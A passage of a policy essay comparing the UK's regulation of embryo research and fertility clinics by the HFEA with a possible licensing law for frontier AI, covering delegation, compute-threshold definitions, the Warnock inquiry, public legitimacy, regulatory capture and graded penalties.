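Purposive interpretation is unlikely to help here. In 2003 the law lords could rely on the Act's purpose of protecting embryos, which covered the new technique. The Act has no general purpose of protecting patients, so judges have little basis for extending it. The HFEA wants Parliament to add one and to bring online services within a broad definition of regulated fertility services. An AI law should state its purpose clearly so that judges have a basis for interpreting it when its definitions fail.

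### The HFEA's proposals for a more flexible Act

Regulations can go out of date too. The HFEA's 2022 discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments* points out that the 2015 regulations permit two named mitochondrial donation techniques. A third, polar body transfer, would be unlawful even if it worked better. The paper proposes putting principles in the Act and letting the HFEA decide which techniques satisfy them.

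The HFEA's 2023 proposals would give it explicit discretion to support new treatments and research. At present it judges whether a new clinical process is safe and effective before clinics use it, then reviews it after two years of use. But the Act does not let the HFEA set standards for the evidence it receives from clinics, so the review period can last a long time while clinics keep using the process and the HFEA learns little. It also cannot require clinics to use a new process only in a research study.

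Under the proposed trials, sometimes called regulatory sandboxes, the HFEA could approve a technique for a fixed period at a few named clinics and specify the information they must report. At the end, it could let every clinic use the technique, extend the trial or withdraw approval. A trial could not permit anything that the Act prohibits. The HFEA admits that the system would need more staff time and might expose patients to more risk.

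Another proposal would let ministers change fixed limits, such as the 14-day rule, by regulation with a vote in Parliament, as they did for mitochondrial donation. The HFEA still wants a clear time limit in the law and public debate before any major change. It also suggests reporting regularly to a parliamentary committee so that nobody sees it as "writing its own rules".

The case for the trials is stronger than the case for changing limits by regulation. Trials produce evidence that the HFEA lacks, and the Act's prohibitions would still apply to them. A power to change the 14-day rule by regulation would save parliamentary time, but the rule reassures people who dislike embryo research partly because it is hard to change. MPs who voted for the rule in 1990 did not expect that a later government could change the limit after a short debate and a single vote on a text that Parliament could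 not amend.

A compromise that would suit AI better is an Act that lets ministers tighten a prohibition by regulation but requires a new Act to loosen it. Ministers could then respond to a new danger within weeks, and companies lobbying for a weaker rule would have to win the argument in public. But a mistaken tightening would be hard to undo, so each one should expire after perhaps two years unless Parliament renews it.

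### Dividing up an AI law

The same four levels could hold the rules for frontier AI:

| Level | Who decides | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | The purposes of the law, the prohibitions, and the power to stop a training run or a release |
| Regulations | Ministers, with a vote in Parliament | The signs that a model needs a licence, such as a compute threshold, and the level of risk the country will accept |
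| Licence conditions | The regulator, subject to appeal | Required tests, security standards and incident reports |
| Guidance | The regulator | How to run a test well or write a convincing safety case |

The power to stop a training run has to be in the Act because a regulator has only the powers that Parliament gives it. The HFEA can publish ratings of the unproven extra treatments that clinics sell to IVF patients, but it can't stop the sales. An AI regulator in that position could publish a warning about a training run but couldn't stop it. The power also has to be explicit, because a company facing the loss of a run worth hundreds of millions of pounds would go to court at once, and a judge would want clear wording.

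The regulator, rather than the statute, should set tests and security standards because they change quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, which leave the method to the company, with rules, which prescribe one. A rule might require developers to fine-tune models with human feedback, a common technique for training a model to behave as people prefer. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear exactly what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

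They recommend starting mainly with principles, closely supervising how companies meet them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. Their advice rests on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If those assumptions are wrong, they say, relying more on rules might be better.

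Most of the assumptions still look right in 2026, but the one about the regulator is doubtful, because enforcing a principle takes more expertise than checking a rule. A weak regulator with broad principles would probably accept whatever the companies already did. It would be safer to give an inexperienced regulator a few blunt rules alongside its principles, even if some of the rules turned out to be clumsy.

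Schuett and colleagues' recommendation to move from principles towards detailed rules is compatible with the HFEA's wish, after thirty years, to move from detailed process towards principles. The HFEA objects to detail in the Act and the regulations, which it cannot change, but its own list of authorised processes is highly detailed. An AI regulator could likewise build up precise rules in its conditions and guidance while its Act stayed general.

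Ritchie and colleagues offer a starting point for the principles in the statute. The regulator they propose would impose duties on frontier developers not to expose society to intolerable risks, to prevent the theft of their models, and to give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their systems. AISI would remain separate and advise the regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises others on cyber security.

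The duty to prevent theft shows how a principle might turn into rules. In the first year, each company could explain its own precautions, and the regulator could hire people to try to break in. Suppose they succeed at three companies because a single employee could copy the model weights. The regulator could then advise every company to require two people to make any copy, and a year later make this a licence condition. Security rules would probably become this specific sooner than rules on testing for dangerous abilities, because banks and armed forces have protected valuable files for decades.

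An AI law should avoid the HFEA's difficulty with standard conditions. If one developer could suspend a security rule for the whole industry by appealing, the richest company could block the rule for as long as it kept the case going. A company should have a full appeal when the regulator refuses or revokes its licence. For conditions that apply to everyone, consultation beforehand and an ordinary court challenge afterwards would be enough, and the rule should stay in force during the challenge.

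Trials could also help with AI, but unlike patients in a fertility trial, the people an escaped model might harm have not consented to the risk. Trials would therefore suit new safety methods, such as an automated monitor that replaces some human checks at one company for six months. They would be a poor way to release a possibly dangerous model, and could never justify publishing its weights, because the regulator could not then end the trial.

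### A definition that stops working

Suppose Parliament passes an AI Act in 2027 that requires a licence to train a "frontier model", defined as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2029 a company trains 50 small models separately, using 4 × 10^24 operations for each, and merges them into one that outperforms every licensed model. None of the 50 comes near the threshold, so the company does not apply for a licence.

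Judges could probably interpret the Act to cover the merged model. Training the small models took 2 × 10^26 operations in total, and a court could hold that the training of the merged model includes the training of its parts. Parliament wanted to control the most powerful models and cared little how companies assembled them. This is close to the reasoning about cloned embryos, although courts are more cautious about interpreting criminal offences broadly.

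Now suppose the new method needs only 10^25 operations in total. The law lords could treat "where fertilisation is complete" as a description, but no court could read a threshold of 10^26 operations as covering a model that used 10^25, so the strongest model in the country would need no licence, however clear Parliament's purpose was.

A moving threshold would not solve this either. Ritchie and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the new model would still fall below it. The threshold would rise as companies spent more on computing, but the problem here is a company that needs less. Ritchie and colleagues expect regulators will have to adjust the threshold and add other criteria, such as the training data, the number of users or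 dangerous abilities.

The Act itself could define frontier AI by capability, building on Schuett and colleagues' description of it as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Regulations would then list signs, including compute, that create a presumption that a model meets the definition. The company could contest that presumption, as under the EU's AI Act. The regulator could also designate a particular model immediately, with published reasons, but the designation would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved it. Ministers already have comparable powers in other fields to make urgent regulations that take effect immediately and expire unless Parliament votes for them.

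A definition based on ability has the drawback of leaving some companies unsure whether they need a licence, which they have to decide before the model exists. The law could let them ask the regulator in advance and treat a late answer as a provisional yes. Because this would still be less certain than a number, the compute threshold should remain as a simple trigger for the obvious cases. Unlike with embryo models, it would at least be clear who was responsible for closing a gap.

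### Leaving value choices to officials

The strongest objection to wide delegation is that unelected officials end up making moral decisions. The tissue-typing case supports this objection. According to The Independent's *Lords lifts final legal barrier to 'saviour siblings'*, Lord Hoffmann inferred that the government had meant the HFEA to settle the "fundamental ethical issues" that embryo testing might raise, subject to a power to step in by regulation.

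Lord Brown answered that Parliament would intervene if the HFEA went too far. Parliament did act on reproductive cloning within two weeks, but the issue was easy to understand and hardly any MPs supported it. An AI regulator's most important moral choices might look like engineering decisions. For example, a rule might let a company release a model if it raises an untrained person's chance of making a biological weapon from 1% to no more than 2%. If 1,000 people tried, the rule would allow up to ten more to succeed on average. Someone has to decide whether the model's benefits are worth that, and few MPs would notice the decision in an annex on test methods.

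One way to divide questions between Parliament and the regulator is to ask whether people would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts. The regulator should decide whether a test network is secure, because that is a factual question, while Parliament should decide whether parents may choose a child's sex, because that is a moral one. How much risk to accept from a weapon is partly factual and partly moral. The regulator could estimate how many lives and what benefits would be lost under each possible limit, and ministers could then propose a limit for Parliament to approve. Britain already does something similar with inflation, where the government sets the target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it.

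MPs might choose badly, and most would follow their party. The regulator would also end up making some value choices, since no sorting is perfect and it would make hundreds of small judgements a year. The HFEA's idea of regular reports to a parliamentary committee would bring some of these choices to light. A committee cannot overturn a decision, but it can make a regulator explain it to elected politicians.

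The objection should also be weighed against the alternative. Without a regulator, company executives decide how much danger the public should bear, and the public cannot remove them. Ritchie and colleagues note that some AI companies have already set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. Officials who act within purposes set by Parliament and publish their reasons are easier to hold to account than those executives.

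## How embryo research law won public acceptance, and whether AI law could

An Act of Parliament binds the people who opposed it as well as those who supported it. It has legitimacy when people who would have decided otherwise accept it. Legitimacy differs from popularity, which depends on how many people like the decision, and from trust in experts. A patient lets a surgeon operate because the surgeon knows more about surgery, but a Catholic who obeys the 1990 Act doesn't suppose that embryologists know more about when a human life begins to matter.

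The Act seems to have legitimacy in this sense. Its opponents have mostly fought it with petitions, bills and lawsuits, and when the Pro-Life Alliance went to court over cloning in 2001, it based its case on the Act's wording. Some of this may be resignation, which is hard for an outsider to distinguish from acceptance. Even so, Britain reached a lasting law on a question that still divides people, and some people who worry about AI want to use the same method.

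### A committee that published its disagreements

The government set up the Warnock Committee in July 1982. Hansard (1984) lists doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian among its members. A philosopher, rather than a doctor or scientist, chaired the inquiry. Its terms of reference left out abortion, the argument most likely to have made it fail.

Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, wrote that the doctors on her committee were at first reluctant to give moral opinions and preferred to talk about professional ethics. Other members wanted to start with when life begins, or whether an embryo is a person. Warnock thought these were value questions that looked like factual ones. An embryo is alive, but so are an egg and a sperm, and a "person" in law is whoever the law treats as one. The committee therefore had to decide how people ought to treat an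 embryo, a question no experiment could settle.

The philosopher Peter Singer and Deane Wells had suggested filling such committees with experts in ethics. Warnock disagreed, arguing that nobody gives up a belief about birth or death because an expert says to. She thought a committee could only set out the facts and arguments clearly and then say what most of its members thought right.

The Warnock committee's report included three expressions of dissent. A minority wanted to allow surrogacy under controls. Some members opposed all embryo research because they considered an embryo a potential person. Warnock replied that one might as well call an egg a potential person, since it too will become one if the right conditions follow. But the members who opposed research still supported a regulatory body, even though it would carry out the majority's decision. This was legitimacy on a small scale,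 because they accepted the system after losing on the main question. Warnock wrote that an undivided committee would have been unrepresentative and might have looked biased.

The committee's conclusion was also not an average of the views it received. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) counted 97 submissions from organisations on embryo research, of which 33 supported it, 36 opposed it and 28 were unclear. Most of the committee took the gradualist view that an embryo's moral value grows as it develops, but only one submission, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, clearly expressed that view. The public sent another 695 letters and submissions, and it is not certain how the committee weighed them or whether it read them all.

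The committee listened widely and then used its own judgement, rather than simply giving the public what it wanted. Its report still had to withstand public argument.

### From defeat in 1985 to victory in 1990

The argument went badly for embryo research at first. Ministers invited comments until the end of 1984, and Parliament received petitions against the research. One from the Margate area welcomed the committee's statement that the embryo's status was a matter of fundamental principle (Hansard, 1984). On 15 February 1985 an MP presented another with over 3,000 signatures from a single Birmingham constituency (Hansard, 1985). That month the Commons also debated a bill by the MP Enoch Powell to ban embryo research, and backed it by 238 votes to 66.

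Seven months after the Warnock report, nearly four in five of the MPs who voted backed Powell's bill, rejecting the report's most important recommendation. The bill never became law, but supporters of a ban were still bringing bills to the Lords in 1989.

Scientists used the delay to show they could accept limits. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority. It had no legal force, and Kenneth Clarke, then health secretary, later told MPs that a researcher could lawfully have tried to clone a person or make a human-animal hybrid. But by 1990 the government knew of no embryo research in the country that had gone ahead without the authority's approval. MPs could therefore judge a licensing system that had run for five years. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the change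 of mood to the scientists' united front and to growing divisions among their religious opponents.

The government then put the choice to Parliament in an unusual way. As it had promised (Hansard, 1989), it offered a free vote, in which parties don't tell their members how to vote, on two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under strict controls. The Lords chose to permit it. The Commons debated the question for almost seven hours on 23 April 1990 and rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193, according to the Hansard record of the debate. MPs then kept the clause allowing research by 362 to 189.

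Ministers said that the government had no collective view, though Clarke and the junior health minister, Virginia Bottomley, both said that they personally supported research. The leaders of the three main parties, Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and Paddy Ashdown, all voted against the ban. Both Conservative and Labour MPs voted for the ban, and the two MPs who counted the votes for it came from different parties, so the losing side could not say that one party had imposed the law on the other.

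Between 1985 and 1990 the vote for a ban on embryo research fell by only 45, while the vote against it rose by 298. The 1987 election had changed the membership of the House, so these figures cannot show how many MPs switched sides. But they suggest that the reversal owed more to MPs who had missed the first vote, or had not yet been elected, than to firm opponents of the research who changed their minds. The inquiry and the years of argument probably worked more by engaging people who had not been paying attention than by converting opponents.

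The opponents tried once more in June, when Frank Field, a Labour MP, proposed a compromise that would have let scientists study embryos left over from IVF but not create embryos purely for research (the speech is in Hansard). Parliament passed the Act without the compromise.

### The case that the settlement never answered

Some opponents believe the process did not address their main objection. The Catholic bishops told the Warnock Committee that a newly conceived embryo was already "a human being with potential". Objections also came from outside the churches. The Royal College of General Practitioners thought experiments on embryos unethical, partly because an embryo cannot consent.

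A 14-day limit offers these critics very little. If an embryo has the same claim to life as a child, a law that requires a good reason for destroying it still permits killing. Warnock admitted that there was no halfway position between controlled research and none. Critics could also use her description of the majority's view against it. She said that up to 14 days the embryo "did not count", yet researchers had to show that using it was essential because it was human. The two statements are compatible, since people respect many things they are willing to destroy, such as old trees, but the bishops were asking for a stronger kind of respect.

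The critics are right that Parliament never refuted them. It heard them at length and then outvoted them, which is all legitimacy requires. The Act's long survival is evidence that the country can accept it, but not that destroying embryos is right. Similarly, everybody could accept an AI law that still let a disaster through.

### Two Hardings and one precedent

Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) applies the Warnock example to AI, drawing on the space race, IVF and the internet. Harding led global policy at Google DeepMind, advised Britain's deputy prime minister, and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* summarises the book's argument that all technology is political, and that in each of the three cases scientists and politicians worked with the public to steer it. According to Princeton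 University Press, the book's publisher, she rejects the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb.

She uses Warnock mainly to make a point about politics. According to the review in the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, she credits the committee with getting agreed rules during the culture wars of the 1980s, and so taking IVF out of party politics in Britain while Americans went on fighting about it. The 1990 votes support her claim about party politics, but "agreed" overstates the consensus, given the 1985 vote.

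The Morning Star's reviewer found the book's case studies instructive but complained that the "we" who are to control AI means official society, with no mention of trade unions. The reviewer also thought the internet was the weakest comparison, because the body Harding admires there manages internet addresses and has no say over what people do online. Another reviewer, syndicated by Nordot, objected that the book spends most of its length on history before reaching the present. The Irish Tech News reviewer praised the analysis but wondered whether politics as it now is could deal with the problems at all.

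The complaint about "we" matters most here, because it applies to Warnock's committee too. Ministers chose its members, and Warnock herself could see no satisfactory answer to why they had picked those people. If an AI inquiry consisted of former technology executives, civil servants and professors, the workers whose jobs were at stake would have little reason to accept its conclusions.

The other advocate is Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative member of the House of Lords. In a debate on AI risks on 8 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she asked the government to consider something like the Warnock inquiry for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. She argued that AISI studies what models do, but nobody is responsible for deciding what they should do. She credited Warnock with settling public opinion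 on what ought to happen long before scientists could keep embryos alive up to the limit.

The minister, Lord Leong, did not take up the request. He said that the law should mostly regulate AI at the point of use, because AI has uses in every part of the economy, and that he doubted whether one bill could cover everything. Baroness Harding asked again on 26 January, this time about superintelligence. Her question was about ethics, but the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied by praising AISI's scientific research and its work with other institutes (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

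Baroness Harding was right that AISI cannot do this job. Testers can measure whether a model gives a criminal useful help, but a government cannot work out from those measurements how much help is too much. She was less accurate about the history. The Warnock report started the public argument, and settling it took six more years, a voluntary regulator and a free vote.

### Where the AI dispute is about facts

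When the Commons debated embryo research, both sides broadly agreed about what an embryo was like at 14 days. Clarke told MPs that the critical point was whether the embryo deserved the law's protection, and each of them could answer that from conscience. They also disputed facts, mainly whether animals or other methods could replace embryos, but expert opinion leaned heavily one way. The MP Harriet Harman said that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had canvassed its 2,000 fellows and that only three had expressed doubts about the research.

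In disputes about AI, a question that sounds moral often depends on a forecast. Suppose two MPs agree that no company may take more than a 1-in-10,000 risk of a catastrophe, but one thinks a planned model carries a risk of 1 in a million and the other thinks 1 in 50. They will vote on opposite sides, and moral discussion will not bring them together. The chair of an AI inquiry would often have to show people that their moral disagreement rests on different forecasts, whereas Warnock spent much of her time showing people that their factual questions were really about values.

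This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, though it isn't fatal. An inquiry could look for rules that both MPs would accept while still disagreeing about the odds. One such rule would stop a company from running any model that has broken out of its test environment. The optimist should have little objection, because they expect that to happen very rarely. The pessimist will want more, but would rather have the rule than nothing. People can agree on rules of this kind before they know who is right, because the rules depend on an event that inspectors can establish.

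Many questions about AI are also moral ones that even perfect forecasts would not settle. One is whether a private company should be free to build an AI system that would end most paid work, even if it were perfectly safe. Another is whether people alive now may accept a small risk of extinction on behalf of those not yet born.

### One subject or many

Lord Leong's reply pointed to another difference. Embryo research concerns one kind of object, while AI is used to read X-rays, write advertisements and fly drones. An inquiry into AI as a whole would have to cover all these uses and would probably produce platitudes.

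But the Warnock Committee's subject was wider than people now remember. It spent about as much time on the family, including sperm donation and surrogacy, as on research. It recommended licensing sperm donation, partly because a ban could not have been enforced without intruding into people's homes. It thought surrogacy wrong but wanted to criminalise only the commercial agencies and professionals who arranged it, not the mothers and couples. The work stayed manageable because it had a clear boundary, which left out abortion. An AI inquiry could have one too if its terms covered only the developers of frontier models and left out chatbots in schools, copyright and facial recognition.

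A narrow inquiry would disappoint people whose main complaint is about a subject it left out. They might well refuse to accept that its conclusions settled "the AI question", so ministers would have to avoid claiming that they did.

### The time available

Scientists were still decades away from reaching the 14-day limit, so the law's slow progress did no harm. Licensing began a little over nine years after the inquiry opened. On the same timetable, an AI inquiry that opened in January 2027 would report in January 2029, and licensing would begin in early 2036.

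Even the inquiry's two years would be too long for AI. If algorithms keep becoming about six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, a developer could match a given model at the end of the inquiry with about a thirty-sixth of the computing needed at the start. Frontier companies would also spend those two years building what the inquiry was discussing.

The voluntary licensing authority filled the gap for embryo research, but it had advantages that a similar body for AI would lack. Public money paid for much of the research, and one of the authority's two founders was a public funder. According to Warnock, scientists also wanted a law because it would protect them from private prosecutions and spare them from deciding alone what was acceptable. Some AI developers have also asked for tighter controls, but they fund their own work and compete with one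 another. A voluntary body would therefore have much less influence over a company that thought a rival was about to overtake it.

A faster inquiry could report within six months on one urgent question, such as what companies may do with models before release, and take longer over the rest. The public would have less time to follow the argument, and in the case of embryos that time seems to have done much to win acceptance. Parliament could reduce this problem by first passing temporary controls with an expiry date, so that the debate takes place under a law that nobody has to regard as final.

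### What public concern provides

Polls show widespread concern about AI in the US and Britain. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, while 8% think development is too slow. In Britain, Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, reported on a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in which 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, 60% wanted to ban AI models smarter than people, and only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest on regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), also from a YouGov survey, found 71% support for a licensing regime. ControlAI campaigns for licensing, so the wording of its questions deserves scrutiny, but the result is in line with the others. Opinion had not softened by October 2026, when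 Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, found that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

These figures make it easier for a minister to propose a law, and they weaken the claim that a nervous elite would be imposing a licensing system. But they are little help in deciding what the law should contain, because a person can support "a licensing regime" without having considered whether it should cover open-weight models, how long an application should take, or what to do if a company moves abroad. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the country uses AI every week. Many of these people might object if a licence delayed a product they liked, even if they also fear superintelligence.

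Polls also do not measure legitimacy, which depends on whether the losing side accepts the law. The strongest opponents of embryo research did none themselves, so the Act required nothing of them. The scientists, who had to obey the Act, had wanted it. With AI the positions might be reversed. Most of the public would support a strict law, and the losers would include the companies that had to obey it and developers who believe in publishing their models. They are few, but they have money, lawyers and the technical knowledge that inspectors would depend on. If they came to see the law as a panic measure, they could obey its letter and defeat its purpose. An AI inquiry would therefore have to persuade a hostile minority of engineers, which the Warnock committee never had to do, and a poll showing 71% support would not help much.

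People who want to halt AI development altogether would also lose if a licensing law passed. To them, a licence to build a dangerous system resembles a licence to destroy embryos. They might accept the law on the same terms as opponents of embryo research, if they had a real chance to win the vote.

### What an AI inquiry could settle

An inquiry into frontier AI could usefully make recommendations on questions such as these:

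- how much risk of a mass-casualty event the public should have to bear for the sake of AI's benefits, and whether it may be higher for medical uses than for commercial ones;
- whether the law should forbid some systems however safe their makers say they are, including AI that improves itself without human direction;
- which decisions a company may take alone, and which need the consent of a public body;
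- what companies must tell the public about models that they use only in-house.

It could not settle how likely a catastrophe is, when a given ability will appear, or whether a particular test predicts a model's behaviour. It would have to publish the range of expert opinion and recommend rules that make sense across most of that range. It would also have no influence over laboratories in other countries, except by example.

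The Warnock Committee's practice suggests some details for an AI inquiry. The chair should have no financial interest in AI and no reputation that depends on a forecast about it. The members should include someone who wants frontier development stopped and someone who thinks the danger is overblown, and the report should print their dissents. The Warnock Committee never published its evidence, and when Hammond-Browning went to the House of Commons Library in 2014, most of the submissions stored there were missing. An AI inquiry should instead publish what companies tell it, except details that would help an attacker, because people who distrust the companies will want to know who said what.

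Parliament could also copy the two alternative clauses of 1990 by giving MPs a free vote between banning the development of superintelligence and permitting work towards it under licence. MPs who want a ban would get a vote on it, so if they lost they could hardly complain that the option had not been considered. But ministers would have to stay neutral, which was easy with embryo research because no government's economic plans depended on it. Lord Leong told the Lords in the January debate that the present government has set aside around £500 million for British AI companies and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (his speech is on Parallel Parliament). It would therefore find a free vote on superintelligence much harder to allow.

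## Capture: keeping the regulator independent of those it licenses

If Parliament copied the HFEA for AI, ministers who have signed agreements with AI developers would appoint the board that licensed those developers. The developers would also employ many of the experts the board needed. Both arrangements could lead to capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests or outlook of those it regulates. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an official who spends years talking mainly to one side may come to find that side's arguments more sensible.

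Proving capture requires evidence that the regulator would have decided differently without its connection to the licence holder. A decision that pleases the licence holder is not enough, because the licence holder may have had the better case. The evidence needed depends on how the capture occurs.

| Route | How it can bend a decision | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The regulator's income depends on the companies it licenses | It treats large payers more gently than small ones for the same breach |
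| Staff | Officials hope to work for a licensee, or have just left one | Inspectors who later joined a company reported fewer faults there than their colleagues did |
| Information | The regulator knows only what licensees tell it | Outsiders who check the same facts find problems that it missed |
| Shared outlook | Officials come to see the field as its practitioners do | A panel with no ties to the field would refuse applications that the regulator approves |
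| Political pressure | Ministers control its budget, appointments or survival | Its decisions change after a minister intervenes, without new evidence |

### Who sits on the HFEA's board

Parliament tried to prevent capture mainly through the make-up of the board. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the part of the 1990 Act that covers appointments, bars anyone who has ever belonged to one of three groups from being chair or deputy chair. The groups are doctors; people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body; and people directly involved in commissioning or funding research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups.

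On a board of 14, the Act requires four or five of the 12 ordinary members to be professionals. In January 2026 the board had five professionals and nine lay members, according to HFEA minutes (2026).

The legal test for a lay member is based on what people have done for a living, so people with other ties to the sector can pass it. One member does freelance work for a licensed clinic but appears, from the count in the minutes, to be one of the nine lay members. She has a long record of speaking for patients, which is a good reason to have her on the board. An investor in a chain of clinics might also pass the test while having less to offer the board.

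Under the Act, a member with a direct or indirect interest in a licence must disclose it and take no part in the decision. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no legal effect, unless the HFEA has provided for an exception. The HFEA also publishes a register of members' interests and hospitality, and members must declare their interests at every meeting.

These declarations show how close some members are to the sector. Geeta Nargund, a fertility doctor, declared in March 2025 that she was a clinician at a licensed clinic and a licence holder (HFEA, 2025). The HFEA's *Meet our Authority members* page describes her as the founder of Create Fertility and abc IVF, where she was medical director until July 2025. Two other members have declared consultancy work in the fertility sector, one of them overseas. Nothing in these records suggests that anyone acted improperly, and clinics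 could more easily mislead a board that had no members with experience of running one.

The Act requires members with a conflict of interest to stand aside only from decisions about a particular licence. A member who owns a clinic must leave the room when the board discusses that clinic, but the Act doesn't require this when the board sets the fees that all clinics pay or revises the Code of Practice. The HFEA's own rules go further by requiring members to follow its guidance on conflicts. The gap in the Act matters little when a general rule affects more than a hundred licensees, each of which gets a small share of the benefit.

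In a small field, even outside reviewers find it hard to avoid connections with the regulator. The only clinic that Roland Green's team visited for the Department of Health and Social Care's 2023 review of the HFEA was Create Fertility in St Paul's, which a serving HFEA board member had founded.

The HFEA's openness makes it possible to notice signs of capture. It opens its ordinary board meetings to the public, records them, and publishes the minutes. Each meeting may begin with a private session for legal advice and commercially sensitive matters. An AI regulator would have far more commercially sensitive business, so without a strict rule about what could be secret, its board might do most of its important work in private.

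### Fees, inspectors and clinics' own data

According to the HFEA's annual report, about 85% of its revenue funding in 2025-26 came from fees and bank interest, and about 15% from a government grant. Almost all the fee income comes from charges for each treatment. In 2022-23 clinics paid £85 for each cycle of IVF, and treatment charges brought in £5.79 million of the £5.8 million raised in fees. A research licence cost £500 or £750, so the HFEA had practically nothing to gain financially from approving a research project.

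The HFEA has a financial interest in the number of treatments, but little in the success of any one clinic. Its operating income was £6.8 million in 2025-26, when it oversaw 136 clinics and research establishments, or about £50,000 for each. Closing an average clinic would therefore reduce its income by less than 1%. The loss would probably be even smaller, because many of the patients would go to another clinic and the HFEA would still collect fees for their treatment. Treasury rules also prevent it from charging more than the cost of regulation.

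The larger problem is that the HFEA's income is unstable. It fell in 2025-26, mainly because clinics carried out fewer treatments, and the papers for the July *Authority meeting* (2026) put the deficit before audit at £299,000. The HFEA delayed recruitment and asked the department to cover the shortfall. A bad year for clinics can therefore leave their regulator short of staff with just as many clinics to inspect. The HFEA is now reviewing its fees and will consult the clinics on a new model, which will need Treasury approval.

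The HFEA also depends on clinics to report how many treatments they carry out. A few have still not submitted complete figures for a period going back to September 2021, so the HFEA has sent them estimated bills. It does have other sources of information. In 2025-26 it investigated 13 allegations from whistleblowers at clinics and carried out 11 extra inspections because of whistleblowing, complaints or other concerns.

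The 2023 review recorded that the HFEA loses between 5% and 10% of its inspectors each year. Many departing staff say they like the organisation but can get better pay in the private sector and see little chance of promotion. The HFEA therefore struggles to keep people, but this would be evidence of capture only if inspectors had gone easy on clinics that later hired them.

Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect from published records. The minutes of the May 2026 board meeting present a 97% satisfaction score from an event for Persons Responsible as proof of a "strong and trusted relationship" with the sector. Trust is valuable because clinics that trust the HFEA are more likely to report their mistakes. But clinics would probably also be satisfied with a regulator that never troubled them, so the score is no evidence of independence.

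### Unproven treatments that clinics go on selling

Many clinics sell "add-ons", extra treatments beyond basic IVF, often with little good evidence that they help. The HFEA's Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee developed a traffic-light system to rate them. Immunological tests and treatments received a red rating, which originally meant that no randomised trial had shown that the add-on improved the chance of conceiving. Amber meant that the trials conflicted. In October 2023 the HFEA introduced a more detailed system that also covers safety and other outcomes.

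Green's review found that some clinics still routinely offered red-rated add-ons. The HFEA cannot stop them if they have told patients about the risks. The HFEA also did not have systematic figures on how often clinics sold add-ons, and Green recommended a voluntary scheme to collect them.

The evidence points to a lack of power, though to a patient this looks like capture. The HFEA published ratings that could cost its licensees money, which a captured regulator would have had little reason to do. In its 2023 reform proposals, it also complained that it had "no enforcement tools" to deal with add-ons. Parliament could fix this by giving it the power to act, which a captured regulator would not use.

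The ratings also show how a regulator can safely use experts with commercial interests. Nargund sat on the advisory committee in July 2025, and its membership list includes her private clinics among her affiliations (HFEA, 2025). A member with an interest in selling add-ons could argue for a more favourable rating, but the committee relies on randomised trials that any other specialist can read. AI tests would offer the same protection only if outsiders could repeat them.

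### A penalty too severe to use

The HFEA has few ways to punish a clinic that breaks the rules. It can advise the clinic informally or meet its Person Responsible, but it cannot impose a fine. For the most serious breaches, it can revoke or suspend the licence, or vary it by adding conditions. According to its 2022 discussion paper, *Regulatory reform*, the HFEA may consider suspending or varying a licence only if it has the power to revoke it, or at least suspects there are grounds to do so.

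This order is strange, because a committee that wants to impose one extra condition on a careless clinic must first consider whether the clinic's conduct is bad enough to close it. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates most other health providers in England, can issue warnings and fines. The discussion paper proposed similar graduated penalties for the HFEA, including conditions, fines and temporary suspension of all or part of a service, with revocation for the worst cases.

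The HFEA asked the government for these powers in 2023 and is still waiting. In May 2026 its chair, Julia Chain, told the board she was disappointed that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, had not mentioned the HFEA's proposed reforms.

The HFEA can credibly threaten to revoke a clinic's licence because it licenses many clinics. It worries about patients who are partway through treatment, but other clinics can take them, and revoking one licence shows the rest of the sector that the HFEA is serious. An AI regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to license. Revoking one licence might cut off businesses and public services that relied on the company's models, and ministers would quickly hear about it. The regulator would also have no small, simple cases in which to show that it was willing to act.

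A fine that a company thinks is likely can deter it more than a larger penalty it thinks is unlikely. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million, and that losing its licence would cost it $10 billion. If the developer thinks the chance of losing the licence is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 million, so it is cheaper to skip the test. If it instead faces a $200 million fine and thinks the chance of being fined is one in two, the expected loss is $100 million, so it is cheaper to run the test.

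An AI licensing law therefore needs graded penalties from the start. The regulator might first order the company to correct the fault, then appoint an outside monitor at the company's expense, stop one activity such as internal use of a particular model, impose a fine, and finally revoke the licence. It should be able to impose the lesser penalties without first proving that it could revoke the licence.

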